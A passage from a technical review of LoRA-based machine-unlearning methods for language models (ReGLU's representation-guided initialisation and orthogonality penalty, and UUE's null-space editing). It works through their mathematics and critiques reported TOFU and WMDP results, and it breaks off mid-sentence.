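The matrix Cov_Δ now combines the two datasets, and the remaining problem is to find the r perpendicular directions with the highest total score under it. By Ky Fan's theorem, a standard result in linear algebra, these are the eigenvectors of Cov_Δ with the r largest eigenvalues. If the directions are written in terms of all the eigenvectors of Cov_Δ, their total score is a weighted sum of the eigenvalues. The weights add up to r and none can exceed 1, so the score is highest when the r largest eigenvalues each have a weight of 1.

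With these eigenvectors as the columns of Q_r, RILA starts the adapter at

B = Q_r, A = Q_rᵀW₀

and freezes W₀ − BA in place of W₀, as FILA does with its own B and A.

Xiao and colleagues credit the proof to SC-LoRA, a 2025 method by Luo and colleagues for fine-tuning a model on a new task while preserving what it already knows. ReGLU replaces the new task with the forget set and the knowledge to preserve with the retain set. The algebra stays the same, but the result is harder to interpret for this purpose, because a direction may have high energy on the forget set without storing the facts to be forgotten. Every TOFU answer is about an author, and many have similar sentence patterns. These shared features could produce a lot of energy on their own, while a particular author's birthplace may depend on a much smaller component.

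### An example with one direction

For example, a rank-1 adapter might be attached to a layer with two output axes. The forget set has an energy of 10 on the first axis and 4 on the second, while the retain set has 10 and 0.5. We can call the first axis shared, since both sets have equal energy on it, and the second forget-specific. If the components on the two axes are uncorrelated, the axes are the eigenvectors of Cov_Δ, and the one with the higher score becomes B.

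| β | Score of shared axis | Score of forget-specific axis | Axis chosen | Forget energy on chosen axis | Retain energy on chosen axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.00 | 3.55 | Shared | 71% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 4.00 | 2.65 | Shared | 71% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.75 | Forget-specific | 29% | 5% |
| 0.7 | −4.00 | 0.85 | Forget-specific | 29% | 5% |
| 0.9 | −8.00 | −0.05 | Forget-specific | 29% | 5% |

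At β = 0.3, ReGLU selects the shared axis, even though the adapter would then hold nearly all of the retain set's energy. The choice switches at about β = 0.39, where 10 − 20β = 4 − 4.5β. The energies and the switching point will differ in real layers, but ReGLU uses the same β for every layer. The same value may therefore lead it to select forget-specific directions in one layer and shared ones in another. Xiao and colleagues tried β = 0.5 and 0.7 in their TOFU runs.

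Both scores are negative at β = 0.9, so the objective would be higher with no update. RILA must still fill all r columns of B, so it uses the directions with the least negative scores.

The example also shows the effect of subtracting energies instead of dividing them. The forget-to-retain ratio is 1 on the shared axis and 8 on the forget-specific one, so a method that ranked directions by ratio would choose the forget-specific axis without needing β. A difference favours directions with high energy, and it changes with the overall scale of the activations. If the forget-set output vectors were twice as long, their energies would be 40 and 16, and the β at which the preferred axis changes would rise from 0.39 to 0.72. However, a direction that neither dataset uses much can get a very high ratio from noise. Xiao and colleagues report that RILA starts with a higher forget-to-retain energy ratio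 than FILA or VILA, although it doesn't maximise that ratio directly.

### What the theorem proves

According to ReGLU's main theorem, these starting matrices maximize the objective. This is true only among projections of W₀ onto r directions, which is the form the proof assumes from its first step. Unless something fixes the size of ΔW, the objective has no maximum, because doubling ΔW multiplies every squared length by four. In the example at β = 0.5, doubling ΔW once would raise the score from 1.75 to 7, and doubling it again would raise it to 28.

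The restriction to projections of W₀ fixes the update's size and is also the source of RILA's output directions. The objective depends only on the length of ΔWx, so rotating every change into another output direction leaves the score unchanged. The objective therefore expresses which inputs should trigger a change, but gives no reason to prefer one output direction to another. If the developer instead fixed only the sum of the squared entries of ΔW, the best update would respond to a single input direction, and its response could be in any output direction. Restricting the update to projections of W₀ is a reasonable heuristic because it gives the adapter a part of the layer's existing output to modify, but the theorem doesn't show that it works better than other kinds of update.

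Another difficulty is that the "change" in the theorem never takes place, because RILA freezes W₀ − BA and so leaves the layer's output unchanged at first. The starting matrices instead maximise a weighted difference between the forget set's energy and the retain set's energy that pass through the trainable part of the layer. In the example, at β = 0.5, 29% of the forget set's energy and 5% of the retain set's pass through it.

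Whether the start leaves the outputs unchanged also depends on a scaling factor. LoRA implementations usually multiply the adapter's output by α/r, where α is a setting that the developer chooses. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, which covers the software library that Xiao and colleagues used, lists it under the name "lora_alpha". They set α = 64 and r = 32, so the factor is 2, but their printed algorithm subtracts BA without it. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the layer starts at

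W₀x − BAx + 2BAx = W₀x + BAx,

which doubles the output's component along every chosen direction before training begins. If the code subtracts 2BA, the outputs start unchanged, but the frozen matrix then reverses the sign of those components instead of removing them. Halving either B or A at the start would restore the method as derived.

The paper links to public code, and anyone reproducing the method should check this line before interpreting the results. A simpler test is to compare the model's outputs before and after attaching the untrained adapters, since the two should match up to rounding error. The same Hugging Face documentation recommends using an initialization that changes the outputs only when debugging or testing.

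### How the starting point affects training

Even though the starting matrices change no output, they affect what the first training steps can do. Suppose the batch contains one forget-set token with input x′ and original output h′, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. After one small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the output for some other token, with input x and original output h, changes by approximately

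−η [ (Q_rᵀh′ · Q_rᵀh) g + (x′ · x) Q_rQ_rᵀg ].

The term with g on its own comes from the update to B. It can move the output in any direction, but its multiplier depends on how strongly the two tokens' outputs align within the chosen subspace. RILA can separate the datasets through this term. In the example, a typical forget-set token has a component of 2 on the forget-specific axis, and a typical retained token has about 0.7. If RILA has chosen that axis, the multiplier is 2 × 2 = 4 for another forget-set token and 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 for a retained one. If it has chosen the shared axis, the multiplier is 10 for both.

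The other term comes from the update to A. It moves outputs only within the chosen subspace, but its strength depends on x′ · x, the similarity of the two inputs, which RILA does not reduce. If a retained question has nearly the same wording as a forgotten one, its output will therefore move along the forget-specific axis, even if the original output had little component along that axis.

In default LoRA, only B moves on the first step, and its multiplier is Ax′ · Ax. Because A is random, this is roughly proportional to the similarity of the inputs. RILA's start is more selective if the chosen directions separate the two datasets, but that selectivity can fade. Both matrices move after the first step, and the forget loss can turn B toward directions that the retain set uses, so ReGLU adds a penalty.

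### Sampling error and cost

The theorem assumes the true averages Cov_F and Cov_R, but the developer has only estimates from a sample. Xiao and colleagues bound the error of such an estimate. If no output vector is longer than m and the N samples are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in any direction is at most

4m²L/(3N) + m²√(2L/N), where L = log(2d/δ)

and d is the number of outputs. For both datasets together, 4d replaces 2d, and the two errors count with weights 1 − β and β. The chosen subspace is stable if the combined error is smaller than the eigengap, the difference between the r-th eigenvalue of Cov_Δ and the next one. In the two-axis example, the eigengap is 1.35 at β = 0.3 but almost zero at 0.39, where a slightly different sample would be enough to swap the axes.

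At ReGLU's settings, the bound requires far more data than TOFU contains. The forget set's total energy can't exceed m², so at β = 0.5 and rank 32, the 32nd eigenvalue is at most 0.5 × m²/32 = m²/64, and the eigengap can hardly be larger than that. With 4,096 outputs and δ = 0.05, getting the combined error below m²/64 takes about 100,000 independent samples from each dataset. Even at 100 tokens each, the 400 questions in the 10% forget set would supply only 40,000 tokens, and tokens from the same answer are far from independent.

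The bound can't guarantee accurate directions for the small samples that ReGLU uses, though the estimated directions may still be accurate. Bounds of this kind allow for the worst case, and the proof loosens this one further by replacing the largest eigenvalue with m², which may be many times larger. A more useful check would be to split the sample in half, compute Q_r from each half, and measure how closely the two subspaces agree.

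The printed algorithm stores one output vector per sampled example but doesn't specify which token it comes from. If each question contributes only one vector, the 40 questions in the 1% forget set can give Cov_Δ at most 40 positive eigenvalues. RILA would then pick 32 directions from at most 40 useful ones, which leaves little room for selection.

RILA needs only forward passes, so it avoids the compute-heavy gradient step in the Fisher-based methods. Xiao and colleagues timed the initialisation of Llama-2-7B on the three TOFU forget sets.

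| Method | GPU hours, 1% set | GPU hours, 5% set | GPU hours, 10% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| FILA | 0.71 | 3.13 | 23.32 |
| VILA | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| RILA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| RILA with randomised SVD | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

RILA's time barely changes with the amount of data because RILA spends most of that time decomposing matrices whose size depends on the layer's width. Randomised SVD shortens this step by approximating only the leading directions. With it, initialising the 70-billion-weight Llama-2 took 0.19 to 0.29 GPU hours. FILA's time rose more than sevenfold from the 5% set to the 10% set, much like the jump that Kim and colleagues measured. Similar jumps in two separate sets of timings suggest that the cause is FILA's implementation rather than one laboratory's hardware.

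SVD ranks directions by the absolute size of their eigenvalues, and Cov_Δ can have large negative ones, so anyone using randomised SVD on it has to keep track of signs. In the example at β = 0.7, the scores are −4 and 0.85, so a plain SVD would wrongly put the shared axis first.

### The orthogonality penalty

For the penalty, Xiao and colleagues take the top k eigenvectors of Cov_R, which span the retain set's representation subspace, and make them the columns of a matrix P. P stays fixed throughout training, and the penalty for one layer is

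ROL = ‖BᵀP‖²,

the sum of the squared dot products between every column of B and every column of P. With r = 32 and k = 128, their settings in the main experiments, that is 4,096 products. The penalty is zero only if every column of B is perpendicular to every direction in P. In that case BAx has no component along those directions for any input x.

In the two-axis example, a one-column P would be the shared axis, which carries 95% of the retain set's energy. The penalty would start at 0 if RILA initialized B along the forget-specific axis, and at 1 if it initialized B along the shared axis. In the second case, training could lower the penalty only by turning B away from the shared axis or by shrinking B.

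The full training loss is

L_total = L_forget + γ L_retain + λ ROL.

L_forget is either gradient ascent or IHL, and L_retain is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Xiao and colleagues fix γ at 1 and search for λ among 0.5 and 0.7 on TOFU and among 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 on WMDP. They attach adapters to seven linear layers in every block, four in attention and three in the feed-forward network. On Llama-2-7B, this gives 224 adapters with about 80 million trained weights, or 1.2% of the model.

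The printed formula covers a single layer. If an implementation sums the penalties of all 224 adapters, the penalty on each layer is 224 times stronger than if it averages them. A value of λ that works in one implementation may therefore be useless in another.

### What the penalty leaves unprotected

The penalty applies only to B, but the model changes by B′A′ − BA, where B′ and A′ are the matrices after training. This matters because RILA moves part of the layer's original output into the adapter. If that part includes output the model needs for the retain set, making B′ perpendicular to the retained directions removes it.

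Suppose a retained token's original output is 3 on the shared axis and 1 on the forget-specific axis, and RILA's direction mixes the two, with B = (0.6, 0.8). The adapter then carries 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 units along B. Suppose the penalty then pushes B's shared component to zero while A stays the same.

| Part of the output | Shared axis | Forget-specific axis |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen part, (W₀ − BA)x | 1.44 | −1.08 |
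| Adapter at the start, BAx | 1.56 | 2.08 |
| Total at the start | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Adapter after training, B′Ax | 0.00 | 2.08 |
| Total after training | 1.44 | 1.00 |

The penalty falls from 0.36 to 0, its best possible value, even though the token loses more than half of its component on the axis the penalty was meant to protect. If RILA had selected exactly the shared axis, as it does at β = 0.3 in the earlier example, the token would lose that component completely when the penalty reached 0.

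This problem arises only when the developer combines the two halves of ReGLU. With default LoRA matrices, BA starts at zero, so there is no retained component to lose and the penalty protects the retained directions. In the full method, the retain loss works against the damage, because the model's predictions on the retain set get worse when it loses a component they depend on. On WMDP, RILA and ROL together gave lower average accuracy on the hazardous questions than either did alone, so the conflict does not cancel the benefit there. The developer could still easily avoid the conflict by applying the penalty to Pᵀ(B′A′ − BA), the retained component of the actual change, or by choosing RILA's directions only from those perpendicular to P.

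The penalty also depends on how the update's size is split between B and A. Halving B and doubling A leaves BA unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so training could lower the penalty somewhat without making the update less harmful.

Xiao and colleagues measured the direction of B's columns with an orthogonality score that ignores their length. A higher score means that the columns lie further from the retained directions. For Llama-2-7B on the 5% forget set, ReGLU scored 0.87, compared with 0.82 without the penalty, 0.82 for VILA and 0.70 for FILA. The improvement from 0.82 to 0.87 indicates that the penalty turned B's columns and did not merely shorten them.

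However, these numbers can't come from the printed formula, which is one minus the average squared cosine between the columns of B and the 128 columns of P. Since the columns of P are perpendicular to one another, the squared cosines for any column of B add up to at most 1. Their average is at most 1/128, so the score can't fall below 0.992. Most likely, the calculation summed the squared cosines over P's columns instead of averaging them. If so, 13% of the squared length of ReGLU's columns still lies in the retained subspace, down from 18% without the penalty. A random direction in a layer with 4,096 outputs would have only about 3% there, so the trained adapter would overlap with the retained directions about four times as much as chance, and the loss in the worked example would be a practical concern.

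Even with perfect orthogonality, when the penalty is zero, the adapter can change a retained token's output. Suppose B′ lies exactly on the forget-specific axis and a retained input gives A′x = 5. The adapter then adds 5 units along that axis, regardless of the token's original component there. The penalty constrains the direction of the adapter's output, but not its size or which inputs produce it.

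A direction that retained outputs rarely use in one layer may still matter elsewhere in the model. Two of the seven adapted layers in each block add their outputs to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input. ReGLU computes P from each layer's own output, so a direction that this output rarely uses may already carry information from earlier layers in the residual stream. Making ΔWx zero on retained inputs would require constraining the input directions the update responds to, as null-space methods do.

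## How well does ReGLU forget on its benchmarks?

Xiao and colleagues used TOFU to test how well ReGLU deletes information from Phi-1.5B and Llama-2-7B, and WMDP to test how well it removes hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B. All three models date from 2023. The baselines were plain LoRA, FILA and VILA, each trained with gradient difference (GD) and with IHL. ReGLU's adapters had rank 32, and training lasted five epochs on TOFU and 100 steps on WMDP.

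For every method, Xiao and colleagues searched over training settings, discarded checkpoints that kept less than 95% of the original utility, and reported the one that forgot most. This rule makes forgetting scores easier to compare, but it permits noticeable damage. If Zephyr-7B starts at the 58.5% on MMLU that Li and colleagues measured, it could fall to 55.6% under this rule, losing about a tenth of its margin over guessing. The paper reports no utility scores for the selected checkpoints. Xiao and colleagues credit ReGLU with "higher model utility" in the abstract, but call the utility of all methods comparable in the results section.

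### Forget quality on TOFU

The table gives log forget quality, where values above −1.3 pass.

| Method | Phi 1% | Phi 5% | Phi 10% | Phi average | Llama 1% | Llama 5% | Llama 10% | Llama average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.5 | −11.5 | −16.9 | −10.3 | −2.9 | −14.0 | −16.9 | −11.3 |
| GD | −2.5 | −11.2 | −17.3 | −10.3 | −3.3 | −13.2 | −13.8 | −10.1 |
| GD + FILA | −1.8 | −8.7 | −11.9 | −7.5 | −1.3 | −11.2 | −16.6 | −9.7 |
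| GD + VILA | −2.5 | −10.9 | −14.4 | −9.3 | −2.5 | −13.6 | −14.7 | −10.3 |
| GD + ReGLU | −0.8 | −9.9 | −11.2 | −7.3 | −0.6 | −12.9 | −13.3 | −8.9 |
| IHL | −1.3 | −11.5 | −12.4 | −8.4 | −2.9 | −14.3 | −16.6 | −11.3 |
| IHL + FILA | −2.5 | −9.3 | −10.3 | −7.4 | −2.2 | −11.2 | −7.5 | −6.9 |
| IHL + VILA | −2.9 | −10.2 | −10.2 | −7.8 | −2.5 | −8.2 | −11.1 | −7.2 |
| IHL + ReGLU | −0.1 | −5.4 | −7.7 | −4.4 | −0.7 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −2.4 |

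*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) defines forget quality as a base-10 logarithm, and the 1% columns confirm that Xiao and colleagues use the same base. A test on 40 questions can produce only 41 different p-values. Their base-10 logarithms include −2.17, −2.52, −2.90 and −3.30, and the 1% columns contain all four, rounded. If the logarithms were natural, the only possible values in that range would be −2.3, −2.9 and −3.6, so −2.5 and −3.3 could not occur.

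ReGLU has the best score in 10 of the 12 comparisons. With GD on the 5% set, FILA does better on both models. On Llama-2-7B, ReGLU improves on plain GD by 2.7 on the 1% set, but by only 0.3 and 0.5 on the other two. On Phi-1.5B, the gain over plain GD is largest on the 10% set, at 6.1, compared with 1.7 and 1.3 on the smaller sets.

ReGLU passes on the 1% set with both models and both losses, but on the 10% set only with Llama-2-7B and IHL. It never passes on the 5% set, where its best score is −5.4, which corresponds to a p-value of about four in a million.

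The averages in the table combine forget sets of different sizes, whose scores aren't directly comparable. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation that makes it possible to remove the effect of size:

p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²),

where n is the number of forget-set questions and D is the largest gap between the two models' cumulative curves of truth ratios. Solving for D gives √(ln(2/p)/n). The next table applies this to the Llama-2-7B scores with IHL. A gap of 0.26 means that, at some truth ratio, the share of questions below it differs by 26 percentage points between the unlearned model and the reference.

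| Method (Llama-2-7B, IHL) | Gap, 1% set | Gap, 5% set | Gap, 10% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Plain LoRA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| FILA | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| VILA | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| ReGLU | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

ReGLU comes about equally close to the reference on the 1% and 5% sets, but the 5% score fails badly while the 1% score passes because 40 questions give the test little power. The 10% result is much stronger, since the difference isn't significant even with 400 questions. ReGLU has the smallest gap on all three sets, so its lead over these baselines doesn't depend on how the sets are averaged.

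### The baselines did better in earlier experiments

ReGLU's margin over FILA and VILA is less certain, because Kim and colleagues obtained far better scores for both methods with the same two models, forget sets and 95% rule. The table compares averages over the three sets.

| Model and loss | FILA, run by Kim | FILA, run by Xiao | VILA, run by Kim | VILA, run by Xiao | ReGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
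| Llama-2-7B, IHL | −1.6 | −6.9 | −0.6 | −7.2 | −2.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, GD | −11.0 | −9.7 | −1.6 | −10.3 | −8.9 |
| Phi-1.5B, IHL | −3.1 | −7.4 | −1.3 | −7.8 | −4.4 |
| Phi-1.5B, GD | −8.7 | −7.5 | −7.3 | −9.3 | −7.3 |

Compared with the scores Kim and colleagues reported, ReGLU ties VILA in one row, loses to it in three, and loses to FILA with IHL on both models. Kim and colleagues had an interest in a high score for VILA, but not for FILA, the method they were trying to replace. Their −0.47 for FILA with IHL on Llama-2-7B's 10% set is also close to the p-value of 0.29 (−0.54 as a logarithm) that Cha and colleagues reported. Xiao and colleagues got −7.5 for the same combination, so their FILA runs were probably poorly tuned.

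The starting models don't explain the difference. Before unlearning, Xiao and colleagues' copy of Llama-2-7B was slightly closer to its reference, scoring −16.9 on the 10% set, compared with −19.3 for Kim and colleagues' copy. But the training settings differed. Kim and colleagues used rank 8 and a random search over settings, while Xiao and colleagues used rank 32 by default and a small grid. Xiao and colleagues' published grid includes learning rates and ReGLU's own β and λ, but nothing specific to FILA or VILA. VILA's score is known to vary a lot with the spread of its random initial values.

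One possible cause is that the plain LoRA adapters were trained too little. Using these adapters with IHL, Xiao and colleagues moved Llama-2-7B's score on the 10% set only from −16.9 to −16.6, whereas Kim and colleagues moved it from −19.3 to −7.7. Five epochs on this set give about 60 updates, and the learning rate for Llama-2-7B never exceeded 10⁻⁴. If that was too little training, a method that forgets faster would score better at the cutoff even if the others could have caught up later. The TOFU results are therefore decent evidence that ReGLU forgets quickly under these settings, but weak evidence that it ends up closer to the reference than a well-tuned VILA.

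To settle the matter, one team would need to run all three methods at the same rank, with equal tuning effort, and publish forget quality and utility after every epoch. Using several random seeds would also help, because each entry in the TOFU results is a single number with no error bar.

### Hazardous knowledge on WMDP

Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B correctly answered 64.7% of the biology questions and 44.5% of the cybersecurity questions, an average of 54.6%. The table gives its accuracy after unlearning with each method and loss. Lower is better, and guessing scores 25%. The table also includes the ablation, in which Xiao and colleagues used RILA (the starting matrices) and ROL (the orthogonality penalty) separately.

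| Method | Biology, GD | Biology, IHL | Cyber, GD | Cyber, IHL | Average, GD | Average, IHL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 58.0% | 54.9% | 37.3% | 39.5% | 47.7% | 47.2% |
| FILA | 59.1% | 60.6% | 41.3% | 37.0% | 50.2% | 48.8% |
| VILA | 49.3% | 63.6% | 26.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| RILA only | 54.0% | 51.2% | 25.8% | 36.7% | 39.9% | 44.0% |
| ROL only | 44.6% | 54.0% | 36.1% | 36.1% | 40.4% | 45.0% |
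| ReGLU | 41.8% | 49.7% | 28.4% | 33.1% | 35.1% | 41.4% |

GD works better than IHL on WMDP, the reverse of the TOFU result. This fits the benchmarks' different goals. IHL replaces the true token with a plausible alternative, which helps on TOFU, where the goal is to imitate a model that never saw an author. On WMDP, any loss of the ability to pick the right option counts as forgetting.

ReGLU's best average accuracy, 35.1%, combines very different results for the two subjects. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses among the four options, Zephyr-7B originally knew 53% of the biology answers and 26% of the cybersecurity ones. After GD + ReGLU, it knew 22% and 5%. By this measure, forgetting is close to complete in cybersecurity but not in biology, where the model knew more to begin with.

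VILA scores lower than ReGLU on cybersecurity with GD, 26.9% against 28.4%. The cybersecurity part has almost 2,000 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about one point, and the difference may be due to chance. ReGLU's 7.5-point advantage in biology is too large to be due to chance.

No single model achieved the 35.1%. Xiao and colleagues list different best settings for the two subjects, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.7 for biology and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.5 for cybersecurity. A developer who wants to remove both kinds of knowledge from one model needs settings that work for both, and the paper doesn't report the cybersecurity model's biology score or the biology model's cybersecurity score.

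ReGLU's advantage holds up better against Kim and colleagues' own scores here than on TOFU. Their GD + VILA model scored 37% in biology and 43% in cybersecurity, which is better than ReGLU in biology but much worse on average (40%). Nominally the same method scored 43% in cybersecurity in one laboratory and 26.9% in the other, so neither score is strong evidence of how well VILA works in general.

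### What the ablation shows about the two components

With GD, RILA alone lowers the WMDP average by 7.8 points and ROL alone by 7.3. Together they lower it by 12.6, less than the sum of 15.1. The two components therefore partly duplicate each other under GD, although Xiao and colleagues describe a "strong synergy". Under IHL, the combined reduction is 5.8 points, slightly more than the 5.4 obtained by adding the separate reductions of 3.2 and 2.2.

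In cybersecurity, RILA alone lowers accuracy to 25.8%, which is close to random guessing, and adding the ROL penalty raises it to 28.4%. In biology, most of the reduction comes from ROL, which alone lowers accuracy to 44.6%, compared with 54.0% for RILA alone. The full method has the best average because it does reasonably well on both subjects. These results suggest that RILA alone would work at least as well for removing only cybersecurity knowledge.

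The penalty is meant to protect retained knowledge, but it also lowers accuracy on hazardous questions because of the selection rule. If the penalty reduces damage to MMLU accuracy, the developer can use a higher learning rate or a later checkpoint and still stay above the 95% limit. The gain in retention therefore appears in the table as lower accuracy on hazardous questions. Plotting WMDP accuracy against MMLU accuracy during training would show the trade-off directly.

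The ablation lacks a control for RILA's central idea, picking adapter directions from representations. RILA also differs from default LoRA by starting with a large adapter taken from the original weights, so both matrices receive useful gradients from the first step. That change might speed up forgetting with any choice of directions. A control could fill B with 32 random perpendicular unit vectors, set A = BᵀW₀ as RILA does, and keep everything else the same. If those adapters forgot nearly as much, picking directions from representations would explain little of the forgetting. Xiao and colleagues ran the ablation only on WMDP, so the source of the strong 10% result on TOFU remains unknown.

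### Sensitivity to rank and β

Two further experiments vary one setting at a time on TOFU's 10% forget set and WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

| Setting varied | TOFU 10%, log forget quality | WMDP cyber accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | −3.3 | 30.5% |
| Rank 16 | −2.8 | 27.9% |
| Rank 32 | −1.4 | 28.4% |
| β = 0.1 | −2.2 | 38.2% |
| β = 0.3 | −2.1 | 30.1% |
| β = 0.5 | −2.3 | 36.6% |
| β = 0.7 | −3.5 | 42.6% |
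| β = 0.9 | −3.6 | 40.6% |

A higher rank clearly helps on TOFU, but on WMDP, ranks 16 and 32 are too close to tell apart. Xiao and colleagues call β = 0.3 the "sweet spot", although the evidence comes almost entirely from the cybersecurity column. On TOFU, the scores at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are nearly the same.

The main experiments didn't use β = 0.3. The TOFU search covered only β = 0.5 and 0.7, and the best WMDP settings were 0.7 for biology with GD and 0.5 for the other three combinations of loss and subject. At β = 0.7, the sweep gives 42.6% in cybersecurity, only slightly below the original 44.5%. Either trying 0.3 could improve the main results, or the best β depends on the other settings.

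The second explanation has some support. GD + ReGLU reached 28.4% in cybersecurity at β = 0.5, but the sweep shows 36.6% at the same β, so the two runs must have differed in learning rate, λ or loss. Those settings changed accuracy by 8 points, while varying β across the sweep changed it by up to 12.5 points. A full grid over β and the learning rate would be more informative than a sweep of β at one learning rate.

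The TOFU sweeps probably used Llama-2-7B with IHL, because no other combination in the main results has similar scores. None of the eight values passes, and none matches the −1.1 in the main table. That score comes from a search over three learning rates, two values of λ and two of β, which used the same 400 questions as the reported result. Yuan and colleagues explain why such a search can make a method look better than it is. Forget quality peaks when unlearning has lowered the probability of the forgotten answers to the reference's level, then drops as the probability keeps falling. Selecting by forget quality therefore favors runs that happened to stop near the peak.

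The sweeps look better for ReGLU when scores are converted to gaps, though. The worst setting, which scored −3.6, has a gap of 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the main result, 0.21 for FILA and 0.26 for VILA. Whether ReGLU passes the test depends on tuning, but every setting in the sweeps is closer to the reference than either baseline as Xiao and colleagues ran it.

### Diagnostics and timings

Xiao and colleagues offer the energy ratio at initialisation and the orthogonality score after training as evidence that ReGLU separates forgotten from retained knowledge. Apart from the doubt about how they calculated the orthogonality score, both measure properties that ReGLU directly encourages, so good values mainly confirm that the optimisation worked. They would be better evidence if they predicted forgetting. The three complete methods rank the same by orthogonality as they do on the 5% TOFU set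 with IHL, but three methods could easily fall in the same order by chance. ReGLU without its penalty has the same orthogonality as VILA, 0.82, so a TOFU score for that variant would have been a useful test of whether orthogonality predicts forgetting. Measuring how much the trained adapter changes the layer's outputs on retained text would also help, since the method is supposed to keep that change small.

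The initialisation times are more convincing. With randomised SVD, RILA takes 0.12 GPU hours on the 10% forget set. Kim and colleagues needed the same time to train a FILA adapter on that set, so the preparation takes about as long as the unlearning. However, Xiao and colleagues don't say whether their forgetting scores came from the exact or the randomised decomposition. For the 70-billion-weight Llama-2, they report only the initialisation time, so ReGLU's ability to forget at that size is untested.

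### Comparisons and attacks missing from the evaluation

Xiao and colleagues compare ReGLU only with other LoRA methods. They omit full fine-tuning, citing Cha and colleagues' finding that LoRA does at least as well. They also omit RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP and which disrupts a model's hidden activations on hazardous text. These experiments therefore don't show whether representation guidance makes LoRA competitive with the usual approach to WMDP. Xiao and colleagues didn't try ReGLU with NPO, although VILA had some of its best WMDP and MUSE scores with that loss. They also didn't test deletion of real text such as MUSE's novels.

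Forget quality also covers only a fixed set of prepared answers. Cho and colleagues, whose team shares three members with FILA's, trained Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent. Its log forget quality rose from −20.7 to −5.0, but it still reproduced sample answers word for word. The score uses a reworded version of each true answer, and the model had become less likely to produce the rewording but could still produce the original.

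They propose a different measure, FADE, which samples answers from the unlearned model and the retrained reference and measures the probability each model assigns to the other's answers. A value of zero means the two models behave alike. They applied it to five losses on TOFU, including GD and IHL, and found that many unlearned models were further from the reference than before unlearning. ReGLU also trains with GD and IHL and could have the same problem. Its 10% model, with a truth-ratio gap of only 0.09, would be a good candidate for this test.

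Every score in the evaluation comes from the finished model's probabilities or answers on benchmark questions. Xiao and colleagues didn't probe the activations for traces of the forgotten facts or run a relearning test, which measures how quickly the facts return with brief further training. An adapter that left the knowledge in the model but kept it from reaching the answers could therefore get the same TOFU and WMDP scores as one that erased it.

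## Can an update be confined to directions that retained knowledge does not use?

Unlike ReGLU's penalty on output directions, null-space methods limit the inputs that an update responds to. If the columns of a matrix H_R are the retain set's inputs to a layer, the constraint is

ΔW·H_R ≈ 0.

An update that satisfies this exactly changes nothing for retained tokens, but it can still move a forget-set token's output in any direction.

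For example, suppose a layer's output equals its input, the retained tokens are (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the forget-set token is (1, 1). The retained tokens and their outputs lie on the first axis. A null-space update must therefore have zeros in its first column, which multiplies the first entry of the input. An update orthogonal to the retained outputs must have zeros in its first row, which produces the first entry of the output. The table compares the null-space update [[0, −3], [0, 2]] with the output-orthogonal update [[0, 0], [3, 2]].

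| Token | Input | Change under null-space update | Change under output-orthogonal update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Retained | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 6) |
| Forget-set | (1, 1) | (−3, 2) | (0, 5) |

The output-orthogonal update preserves every token's first entry but changes both retained outputs. In a LoRA update BA, the null-space constraint applies to A and the output constraint to B.

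An exact null-space constraint would also preserve the whole model's outputs on retained data. If the first adapted layer's outputs on that data don't change, the next layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on up to the model's answer. But representations of real text usually have some component in every direction, so these methods use directions in which the retained data has little energy. The resulting small changes can build up from layer to layer.

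### How UUE builds its update

UUE (Untargeted Unlearning via Null-space-guided Editing), the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, inserts a square matrix U after the feed-forward network in selected blocks, so the network's output h becomes Uh. U starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the model's behavior unchanged, and unlearning adds an update ΔU. Here the columns of H_R are the feed-forward outputs for retained tokens, because these are the inputs to U.

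UUE finds the eigenvectors of H_R H_Rᵀ, which is the second-moment matrix before division by the number of tokens. It keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below a threshold γ as the columns of W₂. The projector N = W₂W₂ᵀ then removes everything outside these directions from the adapter's input. UUE allows only updates of the form ΔUN, which satisfy

‖(ΔUN)H_R‖ ≤ √γ ‖ΔUN‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The left side is the combined change to all retained tokens.

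In the earlier example with retained representations (3, 1) and (1, 3), H_R H_Rᵀ is [[10, 6], [6, 10]]. Its eigenvalues are 16 along (1, 1) and 4 along (1, −1). With γ = 5, only (1, −1) passes, so the update acts on the token (3, 1) only through its projection onto that direction, which is (1, −1). With γ = 3, no direction passes and the adapter can't change at all.

Because γ is a fixed threshold on a sum over retained tokens, it becomes stricter as the retain set grows. Doubling the retain set roughly doubles every eigenvalue, so fewer directions pass. At UUE's default of 0.01 and with 100,000 retained tokens, a direction passes only if its average squared component is below 10⁻⁷. The UUE paper doesn't report how many directions pass in practice. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which applies LoRA to the visual part of an image-and-text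 model, instead takes a fixed number of directions with the smallest eigenvalues. This guarantees that some directions are available for the update, but the retained data may still have significant components along them.

To choose what the adapter should do to forget-set tokens, UUE first strengthens the memory it wants to remove. For each token, gradient descent finds a vector δ that makes the original answer more likely when added to h. The strengthened representation is a = h + δ, and UUE trains the adapter to output its opposite, −a. With these vectors as the columns of H_F and A_F, the objective is to minimise

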